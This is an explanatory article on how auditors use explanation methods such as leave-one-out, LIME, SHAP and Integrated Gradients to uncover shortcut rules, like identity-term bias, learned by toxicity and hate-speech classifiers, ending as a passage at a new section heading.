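# Auditing what content moderation classifiers have learned with explanation methods

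## What does a moderation classifier learn, and why audit its rules?

A moderation classifier is a computer model that scores text for toxicity, abuse or hate. Social networks, newspapers and streaming sites use these classifiers to sort far more comments than their staff could read, and researchers use them to measure how hostile online discussion is. Developers build a classifier by collecting posts, paying people to label them and fitting a model to the labels. Nobody writes down the scoring rules, so anyone who wants to know them has to infer them from the finished model. One way to do this is with explanation methods, which assign each word of a post a share of the post's score. An auditor can average these shares over many posts to list the words that most affect the classifier's scores.

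Moderation classifiers are worth auditing because the rules they learn from examples can differ greatly from the policy they are meant to enforce. A classifier may flag a harmless sentence because of a single word and miss an insult written in polite language.

### From labelled posts to a score

The training labels come from human annotators. When the comment-hosting platform Civil Comments closed in 2017 and released its archive, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, showed each comment to ten annotators, and some to more than a hundred. Each comment's label is the fraction of its annotators who called it toxic, as *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, converted these fractions into yes-or-no labels using a threshold of 0.5, so a comment that four in ten annotators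 found toxic was labeled non-toxic for training.

A classifier reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training changes the weights step by step so that the scores of the labelled texts move closer to their labels. The platform chooses a threshold *t* and acts on every text *x* whose score *f(x)* reaches it. Besides deletion, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists age barriers, warnings and temporary holds as possible actions, and describes sites that pass only the texts near the threshold to a human moderator.

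Jigsaw has offered its toxicity classifier through the free Perspective API since 2017. The API scales its scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, a balance that hardly any real forum has. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70 per cent of readers would object. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers using the API have often picked their thresholds study by study without reporting the choice.

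Comparing a score with a threshold can produce two kinds of error. Over-moderation means flagging acceptable text, and it is measured by the false positive rate, the share of acceptable texts that score at or above *t*. Under-moderation means passing harmful text, and it is measured by the false negative rate, the share of harmful texts that score below *t*. Raising the threshold reduces over-moderation but increases under-moderation. No threshold can prevent both errors when the classifier scores a harmless text above a harmful one. If a harmless comment about gay people scores higher than a plain insult, any threshold that catches the insult also flags the comment. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) bases several of its measures of bias on such misorderings.

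Much of the research on these errors draws on four bodies of text:

- Wikipedia comments: Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, gathered human labels for more than 100,000 comments from English Wikipedia.
- Civil Comments: the released archive holds nearly two million comments, and for 450,000 of them Borkan and colleagues supplied labels for the social groups that the comment mentions.
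- HateXplain: Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation, and asked annotators to label each as hateful, offensive or normal and to mark the words that justified a hateful or offensive label.
- ToxiGen: *ToxiGen* (2022) contains over 274,000 machine-written sentences about 13 minority groups, half of them benign, and the toxic ones mostly do without slurs.

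### How a shortcut arises

A platform's policy is a text that people wrote and can read. The policy of Twitch, the live-streaming platform, forbids behaviour motivated by hatred, prejudice or intolerance towards protected groups. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested what Twitch's AutoMod filters do in practice by sending over 107,000 comments into closed test channels. At the strictest setting, the filters flagged only 22 per cent of the hateful comments. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages, AutoMod removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5 per cent of benign messages that used sensitive words to teach or to encourage. These results suggest a learned rule, meaning a regularity in how the trained classifier maps texts to scores. The rule appears to give certain words far more weight than how they are used in the sentence,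 which nothing in Twitch's guidelines requires.

Part of the gap can arise before training begins. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 review of Perspective that the annotation scheme required only one of these two conditions. Even a model that fitted such labels perfectly would not apply the published definition.

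Most of the gap comes from shortcuts, which are learned rules that predict the labels in the training data but are not part of what the policy forbids. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw gave an early account of how a shortcut arises in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and noticed that early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They traced the fault to word frequencies. "Gay" occurred in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of comments overall.

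A short calculation shows what those frequencies do to a model. In the test set that Dixon and colleagues drew from the same source, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

A comment containing "gay" was thus more likely toxic than not, compared with about one in ten comments overall. A model that raises the toxicity score whenever "gay" appears fits the labels better than one that ignores the word, so training favors it. The statistic correctly describes how people used the word on Wikipedia's discussion pages, but a platform that applies it will wrongly raise the score of a comment whose writer just mentions being gay.

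Words that name a social group, or identity terms, differ a good deal in this respect. In the same data "queer" was five times as frequent in toxic comments as overall and "homosexual" four times, while "atheist" and "heterosexual" were slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere. The association is also not peculiar to Wikipedia. In Civil Comments, Reichert and colleagues counted 14.9 per cent toxic comments among those that mention an identity and 6.8 per cent among the rest, and the classifiers they trained had false positive rates two to three times as high on comments of the first sort. (Their false negative rates were higher there too, so the models did worse on this material altogether and did not merely score it too high.)

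The networks that Dixon and colleagues trained had the capacity to use context to tell an insult from a self-description, but their training data had too few harmless comments containing the word. Without such counterexamples, training does not penalise the cruder rule of judging a comment by the word alone. The results of Reichert and colleagues fit this explanation. Their logistic regression, which uses word counts and ignores word order, separated toxic from acceptable comments about as well as their recurrent network, which processes words in sequence. The recurrent network used rather small word representations, so the comparison proves little about stronger models, but it suggests that vocabulary alone can predict the labels fairly well.

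How researchers collect data can strengthen the effect. Mathew and colleagues found their posts by searching for listed words, and just three of the words that annotators marked as reasons appear in 30 per cent of the hateful posts. Models can also learn shortcuts from features other than words. Toxic comments on Wikipedia tended to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found that their models were sensitive to length.

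A rule tied to particular words also allows evasion, which is rewording a text to lower the classifier's score while keeping the harmful meaning clear to people. Evasions take many forms, but they all work because the score depends on some feature of the text that can change without removing the harmful meaning. An auditor who finds a word that inflates the scores of harmless posts has therefore often also found a word that harmful posts can avoid to get lower scores.

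### What accuracy leaves unseen

Developers usually judge a classifier on a test set, labelled data that they hold back from training. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 means chance. Because the test comments come from the same source as the training comments, a shortcut that predicts the labels in the training data also predicts them in the test set, and it raises the score just as real skill would.

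Dixon and colleagues showed how little the figure can reveal. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, chosen so that comments with the most affected identity terms would be toxic no more often than comments in general. They then trained the model afresh, and for comparison trained another with the same number of randomly chosen passages. To measure the bias they filled sentence templates, half of them toxic, with a range of identity terms, which gave 77,000 examples, and summed over the terms how far each term's false positive rate lay from the overall rate:

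Σ |FPR − FPR(term)|.

This sum fell by about 29 per cent in the rebalanced model and rose slightly in the comparison model. On the ordinary test set, the AUC moved from 0.960 to 0.959. Someone who looked only at the AUC would have judged the two models equal, and might have preferred the more biased one. This is partly because the test set contains few relevant comments. If "gay" occurs in 0.5 per cent of its 31,866 comments, about 160 contain the word, too few to shift an average over the whole set.

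Classifiers do worse when tested on data from other sources. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) trained conventional classifiers on one hate-speech dataset and tested them on others. The classifiers lost up to 54 points of macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that gives the hateful and acceptable classes equal weight. Shortcuts don't account for all of that loss, because the datasets also differ in language, sampling and definition of hate.

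More direct evidence comes from a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one controlled respect. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. This comparison shows the fault without relying on disputed labels or on averages that could hide it. But someone has to suspect a word before writing a pair to test it, and a list of the words that drive the scores can include some that nobody had thought to test.

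### What an auditor can reach

How an audit proceeds depends on the auditor's access to the model. An auditor with query access only, often called black-box access, sends texts and records the output, which may be a score or only a decision, possibly with a category and the offending fragment, as on Twitch. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on a private machine and compute gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly. Some explanation methods need gradients, while others need only queries.

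Auditing a classifier through queries can be slow. When Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services in 2024, Perspective accepted one request per second, and the explanation runs for Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests. Platforms may also obstruct audits. Shukla and colleagues had to create 30 developer accounts because Twitch kept banning their test bots.

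Auditors also need access to the training data to say where a learned rule came from. Dixon and colleagues could count how often "gay" appeared in their own corpus. Outside researchers found that Perspective over-flags African-American English and could measure the disparity. But, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, they could not establish whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts, because Jigsaw had not documented these.

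### The services in late 2026

Perspective, the most studied of these systems, will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no help with migration. It also retrained the model without providing numbered versions that users could keep using. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a later version reclassified around 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation.

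OpenAI still offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. The company can change the underlying model while keeping the same name, omni-moderation-latest, so results from 2024 may not hold for the model a user queries today. Three of the five providers in the 2024 audit disclosed no date for their models, so outsiders cannot match findings about those models to a version.

Auditors who want a model that won't change can use one with open weights. Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on three datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherited Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that take the policy as part of the prompt, so a platform can change its definition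 of hate without retraining them.

Giving a model the written policy may not close the gap between that policy and the rule the model has learned. Paschalides and colleagues tested this on four English hate-speech datasets by running models with and without each dataset's definition of hate. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, CoPE, which its developers trained to apply supplied policies, and several smaller models that choose among given answers. Supplying the definition changed up to 28 per cent of a model's predictions. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 29 per cent of the comparisons and worsened in as many.

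The strongest of these models make far fewer of the crude errors seen in 2017. On HateCheck, a set of constructed cases that includes negated hate and replies to hateful posts, GPT-6 Sol reached a macro-F1 of 97.6 when given the definition. It reached 77.6 on HateXplain, but the researchers had to borrow a definition because that dataset does not document its own. In that case, when the model disagrees with the labels, it may have misapplied the policy, or the annotators may have had a different one in mind. Agreement with the labels is equally ambiguous, because a model can reach the right answer by a rule that isn't in the prompt.

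## How does an explanation method divide one score among words?

To find out which words produced a score, an auditor can change the words of a post and record how the score changes. An explanation method specifies which changes to make and how to turn the results into one number per token, called the token's attribution. Four common methods are leaving one word out, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

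An invented post makes them easy to compare. Only two of its words affect the score, an identity term A and an insult B. The classifier scores the post as follows:

- with neither word: 0.05
- with A only: 0.45
- with B only: 0.85
- with both: 0.95

Together the two words raise the score by 0.90, and the methods differ in how they divide that rise between A and B.

### Leaving one word out

The simplest method deletes one token and subtracts the new score from the old one:

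φ(i) = f(x) − f(x without i),

where φ(i) is the attribution of token i. Deleting A lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.85, so A gets 0.10. Deleting B lowers it to 0.45, so B gets 0.50.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this method to classifiers of film reviews. They measured how much deleting a word changed the log-likelihood of the correct label, so a negative score marks a word that misleads the model. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" because the model gave the correct label a higher probability without the word. A moderation auditor who has labels can use the same method to look for insults that mislead a classifier in friendly sentences.

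In the invented post, the two attributions add up to 0.60, well short of 0.90. B alone raises the score most of the way, so deleting A while B remains has little effect. The shortfall is larger when words are redundant. Suppose a post contains two insults that would each score 0.90 alone and score 0.92 together. Deleting either one lowers the score by only 0.02, so both look unimportant, although together they account for nearly the whole score.

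### LIME

LIME removes many random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the scores that result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. The formula is linear:

g(z) = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present in a variant of the post and 0 if it is absent. The coefficient wᵢ serves as the word's attribution. LIME chooses the coefficients that make the weighted squared error small,

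Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²,

with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between the variant and the original post, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Variants that keep most of the post therefore count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words in the formula so that people can read it.

According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the text version creates each variant by randomly choosing how many different words to remove, then which ones, and replacing every occurrence of them with a placeholder for unknown words. A word that occurs three times in a post therefore gets one coefficient, even if its occurrences contribute differently.

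The invented post has only four variants. If the full post has weight 1, each one-word variant 1/2 and the empty variant 1/4, the best fit gives A 0.20 and B 0.60. Equal weights give 0.25 and 0.65. As the weight of the empty variant approaches zero, the attributions approach the 0.10 and 0.50 found by leaving out one word at a time. The attributions therefore depend on σ, which sets the weights and is not part of the classifier.

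No linear formula fits all four scores, so the one with unequal weights predicts 0.98 for the full post and 0.18 for the empty one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may be so nonlinear, even for variants close to the post, that no faithful linear explanation exists. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the sampled variants and showing users the result.

LIME can work with yes-or-no decisions as well as scores, which helps with a service like Twitch's AutoMod that returns no score. On such a service, leaving out one word at a time identifies only the words whose removal flips the decision.

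Explaining a single prediction can reveal a shortcut that test accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

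### Shapley values

How much a word adds to the score depends on which words are already there. A adds 0.40 to the empty post but only 0.10 to a post that contains B. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players should share what they earn jointly, settle the matter by averaging over every order in which the words could arrive. With two words there are two orders:

φ(A) = (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25

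φ(B) = (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65.

For a post with a set N of n tokens, the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

The sum runs over every subset S of N that lacks token i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The first bracket is the share of token orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i, and the second is the difference in score when i is added to S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that leaving one word out computes only one of these differences, the one in which all the other words are present.

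Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, unified Shapley values and several older methods in a framework called SHAP. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. First, the attributions and the score of the empty post add up to the full score. Second, a feature missing from the post gets an attribution of zero. Third, if the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every combination, the word's attribution does not fall. The result holds for a given choice of what replaces removed words, so an auditor who replaces them differently will get different Shapley values.

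The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of tokens, 2ⁿ in all. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It uses a regression like LIME's, but weights a subset of k tokens by

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty post and the full post, which forces the linear formula to match both scores. LIME's usual weights do not force this, and that is why its 0.20 and 0.60 fell short of 0.90.

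*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applies SHAP to a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. SHAP masks chosen subsets of tokens, records how the probability of "unsafe" changes, and uses those changes to give each token an attribution. Because the classifier reads pieces of words, the researchers add up the attributions of each word's pieces to get the attribution for the whole word.

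The method can show how much of a hate speech score comes from an identity term. In *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*, Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021) trained a small network to classify tweets as racist, sexist or neither, and wrote two hateful sentences to test it. The network gave the sentence about Muslims a 75 per cent probability of being racist, and the method attributed much of that score to the word "muslims". The network gave a similar sentence about Black people 24 per cent, and no word in it had a large attribution. The sentences differ in their last noun as well as in the group they name, but the attributions suggest that the network had learned to associate racism with one group's name far more than with the other's.

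### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients works inside the model, on each token's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the token. It relies on gradients, but the gradient at the post itself can be misleading because a score near its maximum hardly responds to small changes in the input. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the function rises by 0.993, yet its gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so a method that used only the gradient at the end point would assign x almost no importance.

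Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided the problem by adding up gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the post. If x′ is the baseline and j is one number in an embedding, its attribution is

IG(j) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, every embedding moves in a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value. A token's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding (*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, 2021). A computer approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 per cent of the exact result, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

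For the invented post, the four scores do not determine the answer. Let a and b measure how far the embeddings of A and B have moved from the baseline. If the score between the end points is

0.05 + 0.40a + 0.80b − 0.30ab,

Integrated Gradients gives A 0.25 and B 0.65, the same as Shapley. If the last term is 0.30ab² instead, all four scores stay the same, but Integrated Gradients gives A 0.30 and B 0.60. The two classifiers would give the same score to every version of the post that a person could type. They differ only on intermediate embeddings that match no word, which Integrated Gradients includes in its calculation.

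Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give an example where the two methods disagree. The output is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that reaches 1, while Shapley values divide it equally. The researchers call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

### What the sum does and does not settle

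Shapley values and Integrated Gradients share one property that the other two methods lack in general. Their attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score:

Σ φ(i) = f(x) − f(x′).

In the invented post, the total is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. This property lets an auditor say what part of a score came from a given word and check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the two sides and add more steps if they do not match.

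The word scores can add up to the correct total even if the division is wrong. Splits of 0.25 and 0.65 or 0.30 and 0.60 would pass the check, as would giving all 0.90 to the insult. Faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the classifier actually uses, needs separate tests.

The total also depends on whether the method explains the score or the logit, an unbounded number that many classifiers compute before converting it to a score between 0 and 1. Switching from the score to the logit, ln(f/(1 − f)), raises A's share of the total Shapley credit in the invented post from 28 to 34 per cent. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts eight versions of Integrated Gradients that differ only in whether they use scores or logits, which of two baselines they use and which of two numbers of steps they take.

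An attribution does not predict how the score will change if someone edits the post. The identity term A has a Shapley value of 0.25, but deleting it from this post, which also contains an insult, lowers the score by 0.10 and leaves it above a threshold of 0.5. In a post without the insult, deleting A would lower the score by 0.40. A word's credit depends on the words around it, so the value of 0.25 applies only to A in this post. An average over many posts mixes such cases together.

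### What the baseline changes

Each of these methods needs something to stand in for a missing word. A black picture is a natural choice for images, but text has no agreed equivalent. Auditors delete the word or replace it with a mask token, a padding token or a row of zeros.

The choice of placeholder can change the result substantially. Suppose a new placeholder raises the score of the empty post from 0.05 to 0.30 without changing the other three scores. A's Shapley value falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and B's from 0.65 to 0.525, though neither the classifier nor the post has changed. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which most Integrated Gradients attributions changed sign when an average baseline replaced a baseline of zeros. They do not consider this an error if the auditor states the baseline, because each baseline makes a different comparison. Comparing "gay" with a blank shows the effect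 of mentioning a group at all, while comparing it with "straight" shows the effect of mentioning this group instead of another.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline that scores close to zero and carries no information. For text they chose all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they conceded that such an input is not a valid text. Later researchers have mostly looked for a token that is neutral for the model. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding, and keeps the start and end markers of a text unchanged in the baseline so that they receive no credit.

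The case for the mask token is that models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words, so the token comes to mean that a word is unknown. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports some evidence for this. With 25 tokens, a model's output was 0.05 when all of them were masks and 0.80 when all were padding. With a single token, both outputs were around 1.4, so the mask had no advantage, which matters for very short comments. Researchers disagree about what is wrong with padding. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) says the padding token is untrained and so may be close to some real word by accident, while *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests that training does change it.

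The argument for masks holds only for models trained with them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as a baseline because its model was trained to predict masked tokens at every position. Models trained to predict the next word, such as those behind Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, generally have no mask token. A baseline of zeros or padding is unlike anything in their training data, so the attributions may partly reflect the model's response to unfamiliar input.

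### Access and cost

The table compares the methods for a post of n tokens. The last column assumes a post of 40 tokens and Perspective's limit of one request per second during the 2024 audit.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Runs of the model | Time for 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one word out | Scores | n + 1 | 41 seconds |
| LIME | Scores or decisions | One per variant, for example 5,000 | 83 minutes |
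| Exact Shapley values | Scores | 2ⁿ | About 35,000 years |
| Kernel SHAP | Scores | One per sampled subset | Depends on the sample |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights and gradients | Usually 20 to 300, each with a gradient | Impossible through queries |

The figure of 5,000 variants comes from a timing example by Ribeiro and colleagues. Auditors often use fewer, which makes the coefficients noisier. Integrated Gradients takes less computation, and the number of steps it needs does not grow directly with the length of the post. An auditor can apply it to Detoxify, whose weights are public, but not to OpenAI's moderation service.

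### Two methods on one toxicity model

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to the same moderation classifier. They trained the language model RoBERTa-base on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and tested it on another 4,000. The classifier was right 94 per cent of the time, with an AUC of 0.94. It made 118 false positives and 120 false negatives.

These nearly equal counts correspond to very different error rates, because the test set held 3,684 acceptable comments and only 316 toxic ones. The classifier flagged about 3 per cent of the acceptable comments and missed 38 per cent of the toxic ones. A model that passed every comment would have been right 92 per cent of the time. Dhara and Sheth, however, take the nearly equal counts as a sign that the model leans towards neither over-moderation nor under-moderation.

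Dhara and Sheth report that SHAP concentrated the credit on a few explicit words. In toxic comments that the classifier caught, these were insults and emotional words. In false positives, they were often single swear words or political terms, as in a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton and the "deplorable masses". Integrated Gradients spread the credit more widely. In one harmless comment, its largest attributions went to "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165). They conclude that Integrated Gradients captures more context but is harder for a moderator to read.

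The evidence for that contrast is thin. Dhara and Sheth chose the cases, favouring confident predictions, and acknowledge that they did not measure the faithfulness of either method. Their detailed examples also use different comments for each method. The SHAP examples are a toxic comment and a false positive, both with charged words on which credit could concentrate, whereas the Integrated Gradients example is a harmless comment that the classifier passed with 99.7 per cent confidence. The difference in spread could come from the comments as much as from the methods. A wide spread also doesn't show that a method has captured context, since it could equally be noise.

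In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) compared the methods on the same texts and found much closer agreement. They used a BERT classifier of gender stereotypes and selected the words whose attributions exceeded a threshold tuned for each method. The words selected by SHAP overlapped with those selected by Integrated Gradients by 95 per cent, and with those selected by LIME by 65 per cent. This measure doesn't account for how credit is distributed among the selected words, and it tends to be higher for methods that select many words from short texts, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients did here.

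Agreement is usually weaker when researchers compare whole rankings. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that researchers can learn about the model from such disagreement only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and a way of removing words. Dhara and Sheth do not specify the baseline they used for Integrated Gradients, so readers cannot tell how much of the contrast comes from that choice.

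## How do explanations of single posts become a list of rules?

Running an explanation method on 10,000 posts produces 10,000 sets of attributions, more than anyone can read. To turn them into an aggregated word list, the auditor collects all the attributions each word received, reduces them to one number, and ranks the words by that number. The formula for the number strongly affects which words rank highest.

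### Sums, averages and signs

Suppose an auditor compares four words from an invented collection of posts. "The" occurs 4,000 times, with an attribution of +0.01 in half the cases and −0.01 in the other half, which is noise. An insult occurs 50 times, always at +0.40. A misspelled word occurs once, at +0.60. A swear word gets +0.30 in 50 hostile posts and −0.20 in 50 friendly ones. The means in the table are per occurrence.

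| Word | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Insult | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Misspelling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Swear word | 5 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The sum of absolute values favours common words and ranks "the" first. Both means favour rare words and rank the misspelling first, based on a single post. Keeping the signs cancels the noise in "the", but it also cancels most of the swear word's effect, which is large in both directions. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) treats such cancelling as an advantage when averaging explanations of different models, because it lowers the scores of features on which the models disagree. Within one classifier, a word whose sign changes from post to post may show that the classifier is using context, which an auditor would want to know.

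The mean absolute value is the usual choice. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools, and all ten relied on rankings by this measure, which the SHAP software produces by default. The measure suits tables of data, where every row has a value for every feature, but most words are missing from most posts. If the auditor divides by the number of posts, the divisor is the same for every word, so the ranking matches the one by sum of absolute values and tends to favor common words. Dividing by the word's own occurrences tends to favor rare words instead, so a report of "mean absolute SHAP values" is ambiguous without the divisor.

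LIME limits the number of words in each explanation, so it can leave out words that appear in the post. *NormLime* (2019) averages a word's absolute weights only over the explanations that include the word, and counts some of those explanations more than others. If a word is included in the explanation of only one post out of a hundred, its score comes from that post alone.

Okeson and colleagues suggest comparing several summaries of each feature's attributions. The range shows which features matter greatly in at least a few cases, and the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles shows which matter greatly in larger groups of cases. A third measure counts how often a feature is among the top three. In a model that predicted income from census data, capital gains ranked third by mean absolute value but were among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people. Seven of the developers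 tried these rankings and became less sure of what their models had learned, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. The developers also worried about how long using the rankings would take.

### SP-LIME: choosing posts instead of words

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing people a small set of whole posts with their explanations. Their method, SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), arranges LIME's weights in a matrix W with one row per post and one column per word. For text, the importance of word j is

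I(j) = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|).

The value of a set V of posts is the total importance of the words that their explanations cover:

c(V) = Σⱼ [1 if some post in V gives word j a weight, otherwise 0] × I(j).

The user decides how many posts to read. Finding the best set of that size is too slow for large collections, so SP-LIME adds one post at a time, each time choosing the one that raises c(V) most. Each word counts only once toward c(V), so a second post with the same insult adds little unless it also contains new words. Unlike a word list, the selected posts show each word in its sentence.

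People who saw the posts that SP-LIME chose were better at choosing between models than people who saw random posts. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, objected that this comparison did not test the importance formula. The formula takes the square root of a sum, which ranks words in the same order as the sum, so it has the same bias towards common words.

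To test it, they trained one network to judge the sentiment of review sentences and another to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories. They then removed words from each text in the order of each formula's overall ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Removing words in SP-LIME's order lowered it only slightly more than removing random words. Ranking by the mean absolute weight per occurrence worked much better. A third formula, which reduces a word's importance if its weights are spread over many classes, worked best for the newsgroups. On the two-class sentiment task, which is closer to moderation, it did slightly worse than the mean.

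### Aggregated anchors

Anchor, a later method by some of LIME's creators, keeps a word in place and varies the rest of the post. A word w is an anchor of a post d if

P[f(x) = f(d) | x keeps w in its place] ≥ τ,

where f gives the classifier's decision, x is a random variant of the post and τ is a threshold that the auditor sets. A language model fills the gaps in each variant with plausible words. Anchors can catch redundant words that leaving one word out misses. If either of two insults is enough to get a post flagged, keeping either one preserves the decision, so both are anchors. The definition works less well for harmless posts. When nearly every variant of a post stays harmless, nearly every word in it qualifies.

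Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, collected anchors over sets of tweets and product reviews. Let A⁺(w) be the number of times a word w is an anchor and A⁻(w) the number of times it is not. They compared √A⁺(w), SP-LIME's formula applied to anchors, with the share A⁺(w) / (A⁺(w) + A⁻(w)). For toy reviews that a classifier judged not to be spam, the first formula gave a list beginning "not", "but", "it", "the". The second formula gives the highest possible score to a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor, and it gave "narrower", "tipping", "expanding", "mouths".

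Their own formula assumes that an anchor is genuine with probability α and otherwise noise:

q(w) = (1/α) × A⁺(w) / ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻(w) / ΣA⁻.

The sums run over all words. With α = 0.5, the value they used, a word's score is twice its share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. Common words therefore lose points for the many times they are not anchors, and rare words gain little because they account for few anchors. The toy list now included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", though "not" and "but" stayed at the top.

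In the removal test by Mor and colleagues, the average share per occurrence did worst and the square root did about as well as the new formula. This is nearly the reverse of what van der Linden and colleagues found, probably in large part because the tests differed. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words present in each text, so every text lost some. Mor and colleagues removed only the top 20 words of the whole list, and if those words are rare, few texts contain any of them. An auditor who wants to know which words shift the most decisions across a platform should prefer the test by Mor and colleagues, but a poor result on it is no reason to discard the average share per occurrence when looking for rare words with strong effects.

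Mor and colleagues also tested some of the listed words. They took pandemic tweets with the opposite label and added a sentence telling people not to fret over "this crisis". Accuracy fell by 62 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when the sentence said "situation" instead of "crisis". They wrote these sentences by hand, so the result shows how much a listed word can matter, but not how much such words matter on average.

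### Grouping before averaging

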